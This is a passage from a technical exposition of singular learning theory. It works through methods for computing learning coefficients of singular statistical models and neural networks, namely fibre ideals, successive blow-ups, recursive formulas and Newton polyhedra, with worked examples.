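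At a boundary point, the parameter set fills only part of a neighbourhood, so the volume V(ε) is smaller than it would be without the boundary, and the local λ is at least as large. Lin points out that this matters for comparing models, since the parameter space of a simple model often lies in the boundary of a more complex model's.

The most useful rule for hand calculation removes the generators that have linear terms. Let r be the rank at w_0 of the matrix of first derivatives of the generators. Then r of the generators have independent gradients and can serve as coordinates x_1, ..., x_r. Setting x = 0 in the other generators changes them only by combinations of the x_i, which are in the ideal anyway. The ideal is therefore generated by x_1, ..., x_r and some functions χ_j(y) of the remaining d − r coordinates, and these functions have no linear terms. By the rule for sums,

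λ = r/2 + λ_χ

where λ_χ is the coefficient of Σ χ_j². If all the χ_j are identically zero, λ = r/2 and m = 1. Ferry and colleagues give the proof for real analytic maps.

The binomial mixture that needed a blow-up along a line shows how much work this saves. Write v_1 = 1/2 − τ and v_2 = 1/2 + τ for the weights of the components with success probabilities 1/2 + θ_1 and 1/2 + θ_2. The true success probability is 1/2. The differences between the model's three probabilities and the true ones are M_2 − M_1, −2M_2 and M_2 + M_1, where

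M_1 = v_1θ_1 + v_2θ_2, M_2 = v_1θ_1² + v_2θ_2²

So M_1 and M_2 generate the fibre ideal. If both weights are positive, M_1 can replace θ_1 as a coordinate, and setting M_1 = 0 turns M_2 into (v_2/v_1)θ_2². M_1 and θ_2² therefore generate the ideal, so λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. Kurumadani obtains the same value by expanding K with computer algebra and then blowing up twice.

The elimination rule also gives a bound in terms of the rank. Since the functions χ_j have no linear terms, the sum of their squares is at most a constant times |y|⁴, which has coefficient (d − r)/4. Hence, for an interior point where the prior is positive,

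λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4 = (d + r)/4

This bound improves on d/2 whenever r < d. In the binomial mixture, d = 3 and r = 1, so the bound is 1. The true value is smaller because θ_2² does not depend on τ.

Kurumadani (2024), in *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models*, gives a condition under which the bound is exact. Suppose that r parameters have linearly independent first-order effects on the log likelihood ratio, and that the other d − r have no effect below order k. Suppose also that their order-k term is never zero in any direction and never a combination of the first-order effects. Then K is equivalent to |x|² + |y|^(2k), and

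λ = ½ (r + (d − r)/k)

The first r parameters each count fully, and the others each count as 1/k of a parameter. For k = 2, the learning coefficient is (d + r)/4. The condition concerns derivatives of the log likelihood ratio, so one can check it without computing the expectation K.

### Singular functions and singular parameters

The set of functions that a network can represent may itself have singular points. Graziani's *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* shows that λ is often no smaller at these points, though one might expect it to be. It treats networks whose activation functions are powers, so the map Φ from weights to functions is polynomial. With Gaussian noise of variance σ², K is exactly |Φ(w) − Φ(w_0)|²/(2σ²), and the coordinates of Φ(w) − Φ(w_0) generate the fibre ideal.

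Such networks have continuous symmetries. For example, one can multiply the weights into a hidden unit by a constant and divide the weights out of it by the matching power. Let d now be the number of parameters minus the dimension of the symmetry group. The derivative of Φ has rank at most d at any parameter without inactive or redundant units, and Graziani calls such a parameter good if the rank is exactly d.

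Consider a function that no degenerate parameters can approximate arbitrarily well. If all the real parameters that produce it are good, and at least one of them is in the interior of the parameter set, then λ = d/2 and m = 1. Near a good parameter, suitable coordinates turn Φ into a linear projection, so d coordinates generate the ideal. If the rank drops to r < d at an interior parameter, the rank bound, applied to the d directions transverse to the symmetries, gives λ ≤ (d + r)/4 < d/2.

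Two curves in the plane show the difference. Let a pair of observations have Gaussian noise with variance 1 and a mean that depends on one parameter t.

- If the mean is (t², t³), the curve of means has a cusp at the origin, where its derivative is zero. For a true mean of (0, 0), K = (t⁴ + t⁶)/2 and λ = 1/4.
- If the mean is (t² − 1, t³ − t), the curve crosses itself at the origin, which it reaches at t = 1 and t = −1 with nonzero speed. Then K = (t² − 1)²(1 + t²)/2 and λ = 1/2, the same as at any ordinary point.

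λ is a minimum over individual parameters, and near t = 1 nothing indicates that another branch passes through the same point. Cusps of this kind lower λ and crossings do not. (In the cusp model b² − a³, by contrast, the cusp is in the set of true parameters, and the set of possible means is a line.)

A smooth point of the function space can also have a small λ. Graziani considers a network with one input, one hidden unit with activation x^s for some s ≥ 2, and one output, which computes b·a^s·x^s. The possible functions form a line. λ is 1/2 if the true function is nonzero, but if it is zero, K is a multiple of b²a^(2s), so λ = 1/(2s) with m = 1. The theorem does not cover the zero case because the unit is inactive when a = 0 or b = 0.

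Applying the theorem requires knowing every real parameter that gives the function. In one example with d = 8, these parameters form three orbits of the symmetry group, all good, so λ = 4 at a singular point. For other architectures, Graziani obtains only the bound λ ≤ d/2, because the full set of parameters is unknown. Parameters on the boundary also need checking, because rescaling can move a parameter arbitrarily far, so its orbit must leave any compact set. For networks with one hidden layer, the condition holds automatically if the activation degree is at least 3 and the hidden layer is no wider than the input and no narrower than the output.

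### Low-rank adaptation

Ferry and colleagues use the ideal method to study low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a large network by freezing a weight matrix and learning a correction BA, where B and A are thin matrices. They assume a single output that depends linearly on the correction, with Gaussian noise. K is then a quadratic form in the entries of S = BA − B_0A_0, the error in the correction. The matrix C of this form contains the second moments of the output's derivatives with respect to the frozen weights.

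When C is positive definite, K is equivalent to the sum of the squared entries of S. The model then has the same λ as reduced-rank regression, which is linear regression with a coefficient matrix of limited rank. Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe computed this λ in 2005. When C is singular, the data may not determine some entries of S, or some combinations of them, and the ideal changes.

The smallest example has 2 × 2 matrices of rank 1, with A = (a_1, a_2), B = (b_1, b_2) written as a column, and a true correction whose only nonzero entry is a 1 in the top left corner. The entries of S are u = a_1b_1 − 1, b_1a_2, b_2a_1 and b_2a_2. Near the true parameter (1, 0), (1, 0), both a_1 and b_1 are nonzero and can be dropped from products:

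| Entries that the data reveal | Generators of the ideal | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | u, a_2, b_2 | 3/2 | 1 |
| All except the top right | u, b_2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the diagonal | u, a_2b_2 | 1 | 2 |

These are local values, and the minimum can occur elsewhere. In an example with 3 × 3 matrices, Ferry and colleagues find λ = 3 and m = 2 at a parameter that gives the true correction. Other corrections fit the data equally well. At one of them, a matrix of rank 2 instead of 1, λ is also 3 but m = 3, so that point determines the log log n term.

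They also estimated λ by sampling for RoBERTa, a 12-layer language model, adapting one layer at a time with rank-8 corrections. The formula for positive definite C gives 6,112, but every estimate was below 256. Much of this gap comes from the size of the training set. With 512 examples, the Fisher information matrix has rank at most 512, and half of that is 256. The large differences between layers are better evidence that λ depends on the frozen network. In a separate test on rotated digits, the error of the linear approximation grew during fine-tuning until it was as large as the change in output, so the calculated coefficients apply only near the pretrained weights.

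## Computing the coefficient by repeated blow-ups

Once a fibre ideal has a few polynomial generators, the remaining task is to turn them into products of powers, most directly by blowing up, simplifying and repeating. Each step is simple algebra, but the calculation branches at every blow-up, and many wrong answers come from missing a branch.

### The procedure

1. Choose a centre, a smooth set inside the zero set. It usually has the form x_1 = ... = x_r = 0, and the best candidate is normally the one along which the generators vanish to the highest order.
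2. Write down all r charts, with x_j = x_i y_j for j ≠ i in the i-th.
3. Factor out the new variable. If x_i^μ is the highest power of x_i that divides every generator, the exponent of x_i in K is 2μ.
4. Update the Jacobian by making the same substitution in the old one and multiplying by x_i^(r−1).
5. Simplify the remaining generators without changing their ideal. A combination with a nonzero linear term can become a new coordinate.
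6. Stop in a chart when the remaining generators have no common zero there, or when a single product of powers generates the ideal. Otherwise, choose a new centre in that chart.
7. Take the smallest ratio (h + 1)/(2k) over all charts, where 2k is the exponent in K and h the exponent in the Jacobian.

*Blow-up Algorithm for Sum-of-Products Polynomials and Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Hirose, 2023) arranges the charts as a tree. The original function is the root, each blow-up adds one branch per chart, and the calculation is finished when every leaf has a normal crossing form.

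### Two hyperbolic-tangent units

Take the regression function a_1 tanh(b_1x) + a_2 tanh(b_2x) with true function zero. Its fibre ideal has the generators

a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 and a_2b_2(b_2² − b_1²)

The zero set consists of six planes in the four-dimensional parameter space. The generators vanish to orders 1 and 3 along the plane b_1 = b_2 = 0 and to order 1 each along the other five, so this plane is the centre of the first blow-up.

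**First blow-up.** Put b_1 = s and b_2 = st, which has Jacobian s. The generators become

s(a_1 + a_2t) and s³a_2t(t² − 1)

We replace the coordinate a_1 with c = a_1 + a_2t, which leaves the Jacobian unchanged. With h = a_2t(t² − 1), the generators are sc and s³h.

**Second blow-up.** The centre is s = c = 0. Putting c = sc_1 gives the generators s²c_1 and s³h, with Jacobian s².

**Third blow-up.** The centre is s = c_1 = 0. Putting c_1 = sc_2 gives s³c_2 and s³h, with Jacobian s³. So K is equivalent to

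s⁶(c_2² + h²)

and the ratio for s is (3 + 1)/6 = 2/3.

The second and third blow-ups each have another chart. In the second, the substitution s = cs′ turns the generators into s′c² and a multiple of it. K is then equivalent to s′²c⁴ with Jacobian s′c², so the ratios are 1 and 3/4. In the third, the substitution s = c_1s′ turns the generators into s′²c_1³ and a multiple of it. K is then equivalent to s′⁴c_1⁶ with Jacobian s′²c_1³, so the ratios are 3/4 and 2/3.

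| Blow-up | Exponent in K | Exponent in the Jacobian | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 4 | 2 | 3/4 |
| Third | 6 | 3 | 2/3 |

The first blow-up also has a second chart, b_1 = st and b_2 = s. Exchanging the two hidden units leaves the ideal unchanged, because a_2b_2 and −a_1b_1 differ by a multiple of the first generator. The second chart is therefore a copy of the first, with the same ratios.

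In the main chart, the factor c_2² + h² vanishes where c_2 = 0 and h = 0, which happens at a_2 = 0 and at the special points t = 0, 1 and −1. At t = 0 the second unit has no input weight, and at t = ±1 the two units compute the same function up to sign. Since the factor does not contain s, the rules for products and sums apply. Near each of these points, h is a product of one or two local coordinates, up to a nonzero factor, so h² has coefficient 1/2 and c_2² + h² has coefficient 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. This is larger than 2/3, so the special points do not lower λ.

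True parameters with b_1 ≠ 0 correspond to s ≠ 0, where the generators reduce to c and h and the coefficient is again 1. By symmetry, the same holds if b_2 ≠ 0. So λ = 2/3, compared with d/2 = 2. Only the surface from the third blow-up attains the minimum, so m = 1. At n = 1,000, the penalty λ log n is 4.6, while the BIC penalty is 13.8.

The elimination rule provides an independent check. At a true parameter with b_1 = b_2 = 0 and a_1, a_2 and a_1² − a_2² all nonzero, the first generator has a linear term. Setting that generator to zero makes the second a nonzero multiple of b_2³. The local coefficient is therefore 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3.

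### Upper bounds from a single surface

Suppose that some chain of blow-ups has produced a surface u_1 = 0 with exponent 2k in K and h in the Jacobian. Near a typical point of this surface no other factor vanishes, so K is at most a constant times u_1^(2k). All points there with |u_1| below a constant times ε^(1/(2k)) satisfy K < ε. The blow-up map is one-to-one away from the surface, so these points occupy a prior volume proportional to the integral of |u_1|^h, which is of order ε^((h+1)/(2k)). V(ε) is at least this large, and so

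λ ≤ (h + 1)/(2k)

This argument requires only that the prior be positive at the corresponding true parameters. It does not use the other charts or require the resolution to be complete.

For the two-unit network, the bound comes from the region where |b_1| and |b_2| are at most δ and |a_1b_1 + a_2b_2| is at most δ³. Both generators are then of order δ³, and K is of order δ⁶. The input weights occupy an area of order δ², and the condition on a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 confines the output weights to a strip of width about δ². The total volume is of order δ⁴, which gives λ ≤ 4/6.

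A lower bound on λ normally requires checking every chart. Dropping generators sometimes gives one with less work, because it makes the sum of squares smaller and so cannot increase the coefficient. In the same network, keeping only a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 gives a coefficient of 1/2, so 1/2 ≤ λ ≤ 2/3 without checking the remaining charts.

### Recursions for whole families

With H hidden units, one input and one output, the generators are

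g_n = a_1b_1^(2n+1) + ... + a_Hb_H^(2n+1), n = 0, 1, 2, ...

Blow up b_1 = ... = b_H = 0 by putting b_1 = s and b_i = st_i for i ≥ 2. Then a_1 cancels from the combination

g_n − s²g_(n−1) = s^(2n+1) Σ a_i(t_i² − 1) t_i^(2n−1), with i from 2 to H

Near t_i = 0 the factor t_i² − 1 is nonzero, so a_i(t_i² − 1) can replace a_i as a coordinate. The sums on the right are then the generators for a network with H − 1 units, multiplied by powers of s. Two more blow-ups, as in the two-unit example, deal with g_0. The same steps then apply to the smaller network, with the powers of s carried along. Symmetry reduces the number of charts, since one can number the units so that b_1 has the largest absolute value.

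Aoyagi and Watanabe used such recursive blow-ups for layered networks in 2005. *Log canonical threshold of Vandermonde matrix type singularities and learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2008) extended the method to a larger family. The generators are the entries of a matrix product AB, where A contains the output weights and B contains the powers p, p + Q, p + 2Q, ... of the input weights. The family is named after the Vandermonde matrix, a matrix of successive powers. For hyperbolic-tangent networks, p = 1 and Q = 2 because only odd powers occur. For mixtures of normal distributions, p = Q = 1.

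Aoyagi (2010), in *Log canonical threshold and singularities in learning theory*, writes out the induction. For one input and M outputs, the first round of blow-ups produces the ratios

(H + jM)/(2(p + j)), j = 0, 1, ..., Q

With H = 2 and M = 1, these are the values 1, 3/4 and 2/3 found above. Later rounds add further ratios, and for one input the smallest of them all is the exact coefficient. For a hyperbolic-tangent network with one output and true function zero, Aoyagi's formula simplifies to

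λ = (H + k² + k)/(4k + 2)

where k is the largest integer with k² ≤ H. The multiplicity is 2 if H is a perfect square and 1 otherwise. One unit gives 1/2, as in the product model, and two give 2/3. A hundred units have 200 parameters but λ = 5, because λ grows only like √H/2.

If the true function is not zero, a theorem from the 2008 paper splits the problem into groups of hidden units that have the same input weights at the true parameter. For the hyperbolic tangent, weights that differ only in sign count as the same. An invertible matrix then brings B into block form with one block per group, so λ is the sum of the groups' coefficients. *Bayesian Generalization Error of Poisson Mixture and Simplex Vandermonde Matrix Type Singularity* (2019) restates this theorem for use with mixtures of Poisson distributions.

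Recursion works for other models too. Aoyagi's *Learning Coefficient in Bayesian Estimation of Restricted Boltzmann Machine* considers a network of V observed and U hidden binary units, with connections only between observed and hidden units. If V > U and all true connection weights are zero, then λ = V/2 + VU/4. With ten observed and five hidden units, λ is 17.5, compared with d/2 = 32.5. If V ≤ U, this expression is only an upper bound, and V/2 + V(V − 1)/4 is a lower bound.

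Recursions have to exploit such structure because general shortcuts fail. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) gives two of the reasons they fail: the singular points of these models are not isolated, and the exponents of the generators alone do not determine λ.

### Bounds for general analytic activations

*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) follows one sequence of charts for a general analytic activation σ with σ(0) = 0. The network has N inputs, H hidden units and M outputs, and representing the truth requires H* hidden units. At the true parameter considered here, the other R = H − H* units have all weights zero.

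The bound is again a volume count. Let the input weights of the R redundant units be of order s, which costs a factor s^(NR) in volume. A generator of degree j in these weights is then of order s^j. To make K of order s^(2q), every generator of degree j < q must shrink by a further factor s^(q−j), and each contributes that factor to the volume. The weights of the H* needed units add (M + N)H*/2. If n_j is the number of independent generators of degree j, then

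λ ≤ (M + N)H*/2 + (NR + Σ (q − j)n_j)/(2q), summed over j < q

provided that the redundant units have enough output weights, MR in total, to adjust all these generators independently. Only degrees j at which σ has a nonzero derivative at 0 occur, and n_j is M times the number of monomials of degree j in N variables.

Kurumadani describes the best choice of q as a shopping problem. A buyer with a budget of NR may buy at most MR items. There are n_j items of price j, and the buyer takes the cheapest first and may buy a fraction of an item. The bound on 2λ is (M + N)H* plus the number of items bought. In the two-unit example, the budget is 2 and there is one item at each of the prices 1, 3, 5, .... The buyer gets the first item and a third of the second, so 2λ ≤ 4/3.

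For one input, one output and true function zero, the rule gives these bounds:

| Activation | Degrees that occur | H = 2 | H = 4 | H = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(x) | 1, 3, 5, 7, ... | 2/3 | 1 | 3/2 |
| x/(1 + e^(−x)), or swish | 1, 2, 4, 6, ... | 3/4 | 9/8 | 5/3 |
| e^x − 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, ... | 3/4 | 7/6 | 15/8 |

In each column, d/2 equals H. The first and third rows agree with Aoyagi's exact formula, which covers degrees with equal gaps but not those for swish, whose gaps are unequal.

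The theorem assumes that certain functions of the input are linearly independent. They are independent if the inputs have a positive density near the origin and the true units' input weights are nonzero and differ by more than a sign. For polynomial activations, Kurumadani treats only the case H* = 0, apart from the linear network.

With more than one input, the bound can be too large. For a linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, where the true function is zero, the bound is 2 but the exact value is 3/2. The proof uses only charts in which the redundant units' input weights are in general position, and the smallest ratio may occur in a chart it omits.

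The same happens if the two hidden units are hyperbolic tangents. Kurumadani's rule again gives 2, but the recursion in Aoyagi's 2010 paper gives 5/3. The difference comes from parameters at which the two units' input weight vectors are nearly parallel. We write these vectors as s(1, u) and s(t, tu + y), which are parallel when y = 0. This change of coordinates has Jacobian s³. Let a_k1 and a_k2 be the weights from the two units to output k, and let c_k = a_k1 + a_k2t. The generators of degree 1 reduce to sc_1, sc_2, sa_12y and sa_22y, and all others are divisible by s³. If c_1, c_2 and y are each s² times a new coordinate, then s³ divides every generator and the Jacobian becomes s⁹. The ratio is therefore (9 + 1)/(2·3) = 5/3. Aoyagi conjectured that the recursive bounds for several inputs are exact.

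### How the calculation goes wrong

A missed chart can only make the answer too large, because it removes candidates from a minimum. In the two-unit example, someone who finds a chart in product form after the second blow-up and stops there reports 3/4. Kurumadani gives a longer example with one input, one output, four hyperbolic-tangent units and the true function tanh(x). At a parameter where one unit reproduces the true function and the other three have zero weights, successive stages produce the candidates 5/2, 2, 11/6, 15/8, 19/10 and 5/2. The smallest, 11/6, appears only after several blow-ups, in the chart that remained unresolved at each earlier stage.

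The value 11/6 is the local coefficient at one true parameter, not the learning coefficient of that model. The network also computes tanh(x) if all four units have input weight 1 and three of them have output weight zero, and the local coefficient there is 5/3. Kurumadani points out in the earlier paper on semi-regular models that K is zero at every true parameter, but its derivatives can differ from one to another. Which kind of true parameter determines the learning coefficient may depend on the size of the network. With one input and one output and up to eight redundant units, the bound is smaller when the redundant units share a true unit's input weight. The two bounds are equal at nine redundant units, and from ten on, the bound is smaller when the redundant units have zero weights.

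A poor centre can prevent the calculation from ending. Hirose discusses a rule for sums of two monomials that removes common factors, picks the variable with the lowest exponent from each monomial, and blows up where both variables vanish. The rule sounds economical, but there are functions for which it never stops. One can see how this happens with

K = x⁴ + y⁴z²

The rule selects the centre x = z = 0. Substituting x = x_1z gives z²(x_1⁴z² + y⁴), where the bracket is the original function with x and y exchanged. Repeating the step p times produces the ratio (p + 1)/(2p), so the values 1, 3/4, 2/3, 5/8, ... approach λ = 1/2 but never reach it. Blowing up x = y = 0 instead gives y⁴(x_1⁴ + z²) with Jacobian y in one chart, which immediately yields the ratio 2/4. Hirose proves that a rule based on the largest differences between exponents always terminates for non-negative sums of two monomials.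 For sums of more monomials, Hirose's algorithm gives an upper bound on λ.

Other poor choices of centre only add unnecessary blow-ups. For example, starting the two-unit calculation by blowing up the origin of the four-dimensional space gives a new surface with ratio 4/4 = 1. In the chart a_1 = s, the remaining generators simplify to a new coordinate c and s²a_2b_2³(1 − a_2²). The factor b_2³ still requires the same three blow-ups as before.

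An error in the Jacobian can make the computed coefficient too large or too small. In the two-unit example, keeping only the factor s from the first blow-up would give (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3, which is below the lower bound of 1/2.

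## Computing the coefficient from a Newton polyhedron

For the cusp, the single substitution a = u²q, b = u³q² replaced three blow-ups. Such substitutions, which write each old variable as a product of powers of the new ones, come from the Newton polyhedron, a convex figure drawn from the exponents of K. In favourable cases, the polyhedron gives λ and m without any substitution.

### The polyhedron and the diagonal

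To construct the Newton polyhedron of K, we move the true parameter to the origin and expand K in a power series. Each term with a nonzero coefficient gives a point whose coordinates are the term's exponents. In two variables, for example, a^i b^j gives the point (i, j). The Newton polyhedron is the convex hull of these points and all points that are at least as large as one of them in every coordinate. A face is the set of points in the polyhedron where some linear function with non-negative coefficients takes its smallest value. Bounded faces are called compact.

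The diagonal ray consists of the points (t, ..., t) with t > 0. It enters the polyhedron at a boundary point (δ, ..., δ), and δ is called the Newton distance. (It is unrelated to the δ = √(2ε) of the volume calculations.) If K satisfies a condition on its faces, explained below, then

λ = 1/δ

m = d − (dimension of the smallest face containing (δ, ..., δ))

K = a⁴b² has one exponent vector, (4, 2), so its polyhedron is the quadrant with that corner. The diagonal enters at (4, 4), so λ = 1/4, and this point lies on the vertical edge, so m = 1. For the product model, the diagonal enters at (2, 2), so λ = 1/2. This point is a vertex, which has dimension 0, so m = 2.

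The cusp model has K = (b² − a³)² = b⁴ − 2a³b² + a⁶, up to the factor 1/2. Its exponents (0, 4), (3, 2) and (6, 0) all lie on the line 2x + 3y = 12. The diagonal point (δ, δ) lies on this line when δ = 12/5. This point is in the interior of the edge, so λ = 1/δ = 5/12 and m = 1.

*Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (2025) treats the sum of squares of c coordinates as an ideal. For this example, δ = 2/c, and the rule agrees with Laplace's method.

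### An upper bound that always holds

Half of the rule, the inequality λ ≤ 1/δ, needs no condition on the faces. Give each variable w_j a weight β_j ≥ 0, and consider a box in which |w_j| is at most a small constant times ε^(β_j). Write β·α for the sum of the products β_jα_j. In the box, a monomial with exponents α is at most of order ε^(β·α). Suppose that β·α ≥ 1 at every point of the polyhedron. Near the origin, as Lin shows, finitely many of its monomials bound an analytic function, so K is at most of order ε throughout the box. The volume of the box is of order ε^(β_1+...+β_d), and therefore

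λ ≤ β_1 + ... + β_d

Since (δ, ..., δ) lies in the polyhedron, the weights satisfy δ(β_1 + ... + β_d) ≥ 1. Equality holds if the plane β·x = 1 touches the polyhedron at that point, so the best weights give λ ≤ 1/δ. For the cusp, the best weights are 1/6 and 1/4, which match the scaling that gave its volume.

The argument assumes only that the true parameter is an interior point and that the prior is positive there. Any admissible weights give a bound, not just the best ones. Lin's proof of the rank bound (d + r)/4 amounts to giving weight 1/2 to r coordinates and 1/4 to the others. Murfet and Troiani use the same polyhedron to bound λ for Turing machines.

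### Toric coordinates

To show that λ equals 1/δ, we need a resolution, and the polyhedron supplies one. For each vertex, take all vectors v with non-negative entries for which v·α is smallest at that vertex. These vectors form a cone, and the cones of all the vertices make up the normal fan, which fills the region of non-negative vectors. Now cut the cones into smaller ones until each has d integer generators v_1, ..., v_d with determinant 1 or −1. Each small cone gives a chart with the substitution

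w_j = u_1^(v_1j) ··· u_d^(v_dj)

where v_ij is the j-th entry of v_i. Together the charts form a toric map.

Let |v| be the sum of the entries of v, and N(v) the smallest value of v·α on the polyhedron. The substitution turns a monomial with exponents α into the product of the powers u_i^(v_i·α). In each chart, one vertex minimises all d of these exponents, so its monomial can be factored out:

K = u_1^(N(v_1)) ··· u_d^(N(v_d)) · R(u)

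with R(0) ≠ 0. The exponent of u_i in the Jacobian is |v_i| − 1, and the ratio for u_i is therefore |v_i|/N(v_i).

The plane v_i·x = N(v_i) touches the polyhedron and crosses the diagonal at t = N(v_i)/|v_i|, the reciprocal of this ratio. No such plane crosses the diagonal beyond t = δ, and those that touch the polyhedron at (δ, ..., δ) cross the diagonal at that point. If R has no zeros, the smallest ratio is therefore 1/δ. The multiplicity m is the largest number of planes through (δ, ..., δ) that come from a single chart, as in the formula above.

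For the cusp, the vector (2, 3) is perpendicular to the edge and separates the cones of the two vertices. We add (1, 1) and (1, 2) to make all the determinants equal to 1. The vectors (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 3) correspond to the curves E₁, E₂ and E₃, with the same exponents as before. The chart for (2, 3) and (1, 2) is the substitution a = u²q, b = u³q².

A prior proportional to |w_1|^(τ_1) ··· |w_d|^(τ_d) adds v_i·τ to the Jacobian exponent of u_i. Lin accounts for this by replacing the diagonal with the ray t(τ_1 + 1, ..., τ_d + 1), which enters the polyhedron at t = 1/λ. With a prior proportional to |a|, the ray for the product model is (2t, t). It enters at (4, 2), on the horizontal edge, when t = 2. So λ = 1/2 and m = 1, which matches the result from the zeta function.

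### The condition on the faces

The argument can fail if R vanishes on one of the surfaces u_i = 0. The face polynomial K_γ of a compact face γ is the sum of the terms of K whose exponents lie on γ. Over the origin, R is a face polynomial in the new coordinates, up to a product of powers. R therefore has a zero over the origin exactly when some face polynomial is zero at a point "off the axes", meaning a point whose coordinates are all nonzero.

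The usual condition goes back to Varchenko's *Newton polyhedra and estimation of oscillating integrals* (1976). A function f is nondegenerate if no face polynomial f_γ has a zero off the axes where all its first derivatives also vanish. Then the zeros of R are simple, R can serve as a coordinate near them, and the toric map resolves f.

Because K is a divergence, it is never negative, and neither are its face polynomials. Any zero of a face polynomial is therefore a minimum, where all first derivatives vanish. So K is nondegenerate only if its face polynomials have no zeros off the coordinate hyperplanes. Near the origin, K then lies between two positive multiples of the sum of its vertex monomials, so its zero set there is a union of coordinate subspaces.

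The cusp model fails this test because its face polynomial on the edge is K itself, which vanishes to order 2 along the curve b² = a³. The rule still gave the correct λ. *Oscillatory Integral Decay, Sublevel Set Growth, and the Newton Polyhedron* (Greenblatt, 2008) shows that λ = 1/δ if the zeros of the face polynomials off the axes have order at most δ. A zero of order r has a local threshold of at least 1/r, so a zero of order at most δ cannot lower the minimum below 1/δ. The cusp meets this condition because its zeros have order 2 and δ = 12/5.

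A Gaussian model with mean (a − b)² and true mean 0 violates even this weaker condition. Up to a factor, K = (a − b)⁴, whose exponents lie on the line x + y = 4. So δ = 2, and the rule would give λ = 1/2. But K depends only on a − b, and its true coefficient is 1/4. Blowing up the origin with a = s and b = st gives

K = s⁴(1 − t)⁴, Jacobian s

The ratio for s is 2/4, the value from the polygon. The factor (1 − t)⁴ has a smaller ratio, 1/4. This factor comes from the face polynomial's root t = 1, whose multiplicity, 4, exceeds δ = 2. Taking u = a − b as a coordinate turns K into u⁴. The new polygon is the region x ≥ 4, which the diagonal enters at (4, 4), so λ = 1/4.

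If the largest order r of such a zero exceeds δ, Greenblatt's estimates still give

1/r ≤ λ ≤ 1/δ

For (a − b)⁴, λ equals the lower bound, but in other cases it lies strictly between the two bounds. Lin's example (a + b)² + b⁴ has δ = 1 and r = 2, so 1/2 ≤ λ ≤ 1. Substituting u = a + b gives u² + b⁴, so λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. The equal-weight mixture of two binomials has a divergence equivalent to this function, so its λ was also 3/4.

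The Newton polygon can give the wrong multiplicity m even when it gives the right λ. Rotating the product model by 45 degrees gives K = (a² − b²)², up to a factor. The diagonal now meets the polygon inside an edge, at δ = 2, which suggests m = 1, but m is still 2 because a rotation cannot change it. The face polynomial on this edge has zeros of order exactly δ. In two variables, Greenblatt proves that m = 2 whenever the face polynomial on the edge that the diagonal meets has a zero of order δ.

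A prior can also make the rule fail. For the cusp with a prior proportional to |a|, λ = 1/2, but the rule gives 7/12 because the ray (2t, t) meets the line 2x + 3y = 12 at t = 12/7. The value 1/2 comes from the rest of the curve, where the prior is positive and the exponent is 1/2. The rule fails here because changing the ray lowers the distance from 12/5 to 12/7, which is less than the order of the zero, 2.

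### Why two variables are easier

In the plane, a suitable change of coordinates always repairs the polygon. Suppose that an edge lies on the line px + qy = N, where p and q have no common factor. Apart from powers of a and b, its face polynomial is a product of factors b^p − c·a^q. If one factor occurs r times, then N ≥ rpq, and

δ ≥ N/(p + q) ≥ r·pq/(p + q)

Because pq is at least p + q when p and q are both at least 2, r can exceed δ only if p = 1 or q = 1. If p = 1, the factor is b − c·a^q, which can replace b as a coordinate, and the case q = 1 is similar. Varchenko calls coordinates adapted if they make δ as large as possible, and proves that in two variables adapted coordinates exist and give the correct exponent. Finding them may take infinitely many substitutions, a problem Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues solve for polynomials.

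With three variables there may be no such coordinates. Greenblatt's example, read as a model with Gaussian noise of variance 1 and true mean 0, has mean

f = a⁴ + ta² + b² + c²

where t is a fixed number. Since K = f²/2, λ is half the threshold of f at the origin. It is 3/4 if t > 0, 5/8 if t = 0 and 1/2 if t < 0. The polyhedron gives the correct value in the first two cases, but 3/4 in the last one. If t < 0, f vanishes on a cone, along which K has order 2, while δ is only 4/3.

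No change of coordinates straightens this cone. In any coordinates, the lowest-order part of f is an invertible quadratic form in three variables, and the polyhedron of such a form contains the point (2/3, 2/3, 2/3). The polyhedron of K therefore has δ ≤ 4/3 in every coordinate system, so the rule never gives less than 3/4. Blowing up the origin separates the lines of the cone, and the ratio along the cone's surface is then 1/2.

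### From oscillating integrals to statistics

Varchenko's own theorem concerns the integral of exp(iτf) against a smooth function when τ is large. Vladimir Arnold had conjectured that the Newton distance determines how fast this integral decays. Varchenko proved that, if f is nondegenerate and δ > 1, the integral decays as τ^(−1/δ), up to a power of log τ. For nondegenerate f with δ ≤ 1, he proved only that the decay is at least this fast, and he gave an example in five variables where it is faster. If δ > 1, the decay is no faster than τ^(−1/δ) even for degenerate f, which corresponds to the bound λ ≤ 1/δ. *Newton polyhedra and weighted oscillatory integrals with smooth phases* (2014) considers extensions to integrals with a weight, which corresponds to the prior.

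A regular model with d parameters has δ = 2/d, so the restriction δ > 1 would exclude every regular model with two or more parameters. The restriction is unnecessary when K is a divergence, because K is then never negative and the marginal likelihood contains exp(−nK), which does not oscillate.

In *Newton Diagram and Stochastic Complexity in Mixture of Binomial Distributions* (2004), Yamazaki and Watanabe used the compact faces of the Newton polyhedron to search for resolution maps and found the exact free energy coefficient of a binomial mixture. Aoyagi combined toric maps with recursive blow-ups to obtain the exact formulas for layered networks with one input.

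Lin extended the method from functions to ideals. The polyhedron of an ideal contains the exponents of all its members, and the polyhedron of the sum of squares of its generators is twice as large. An ideal with distance l therefore has λ = 1/(2l) if the true parameter is interior, the prior is a monomial times a positive smooth function, and the ideal is sos-nondegenerate ("sos" stands for sum of squares). The last condition means that, on each compact face, the face polynomials of the generators have no common zero off the axes. Lin proves that this condition does not depend on the choice of generators and that ideals generated by monomials always satisfy it. If an ideal is not sos-nondegenerate, 1/(2l) is still an upper bound on λ. Lin also published software for the computer algebra system Singular that finds the polyhedron and checks the condition.

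### Functions that change sign

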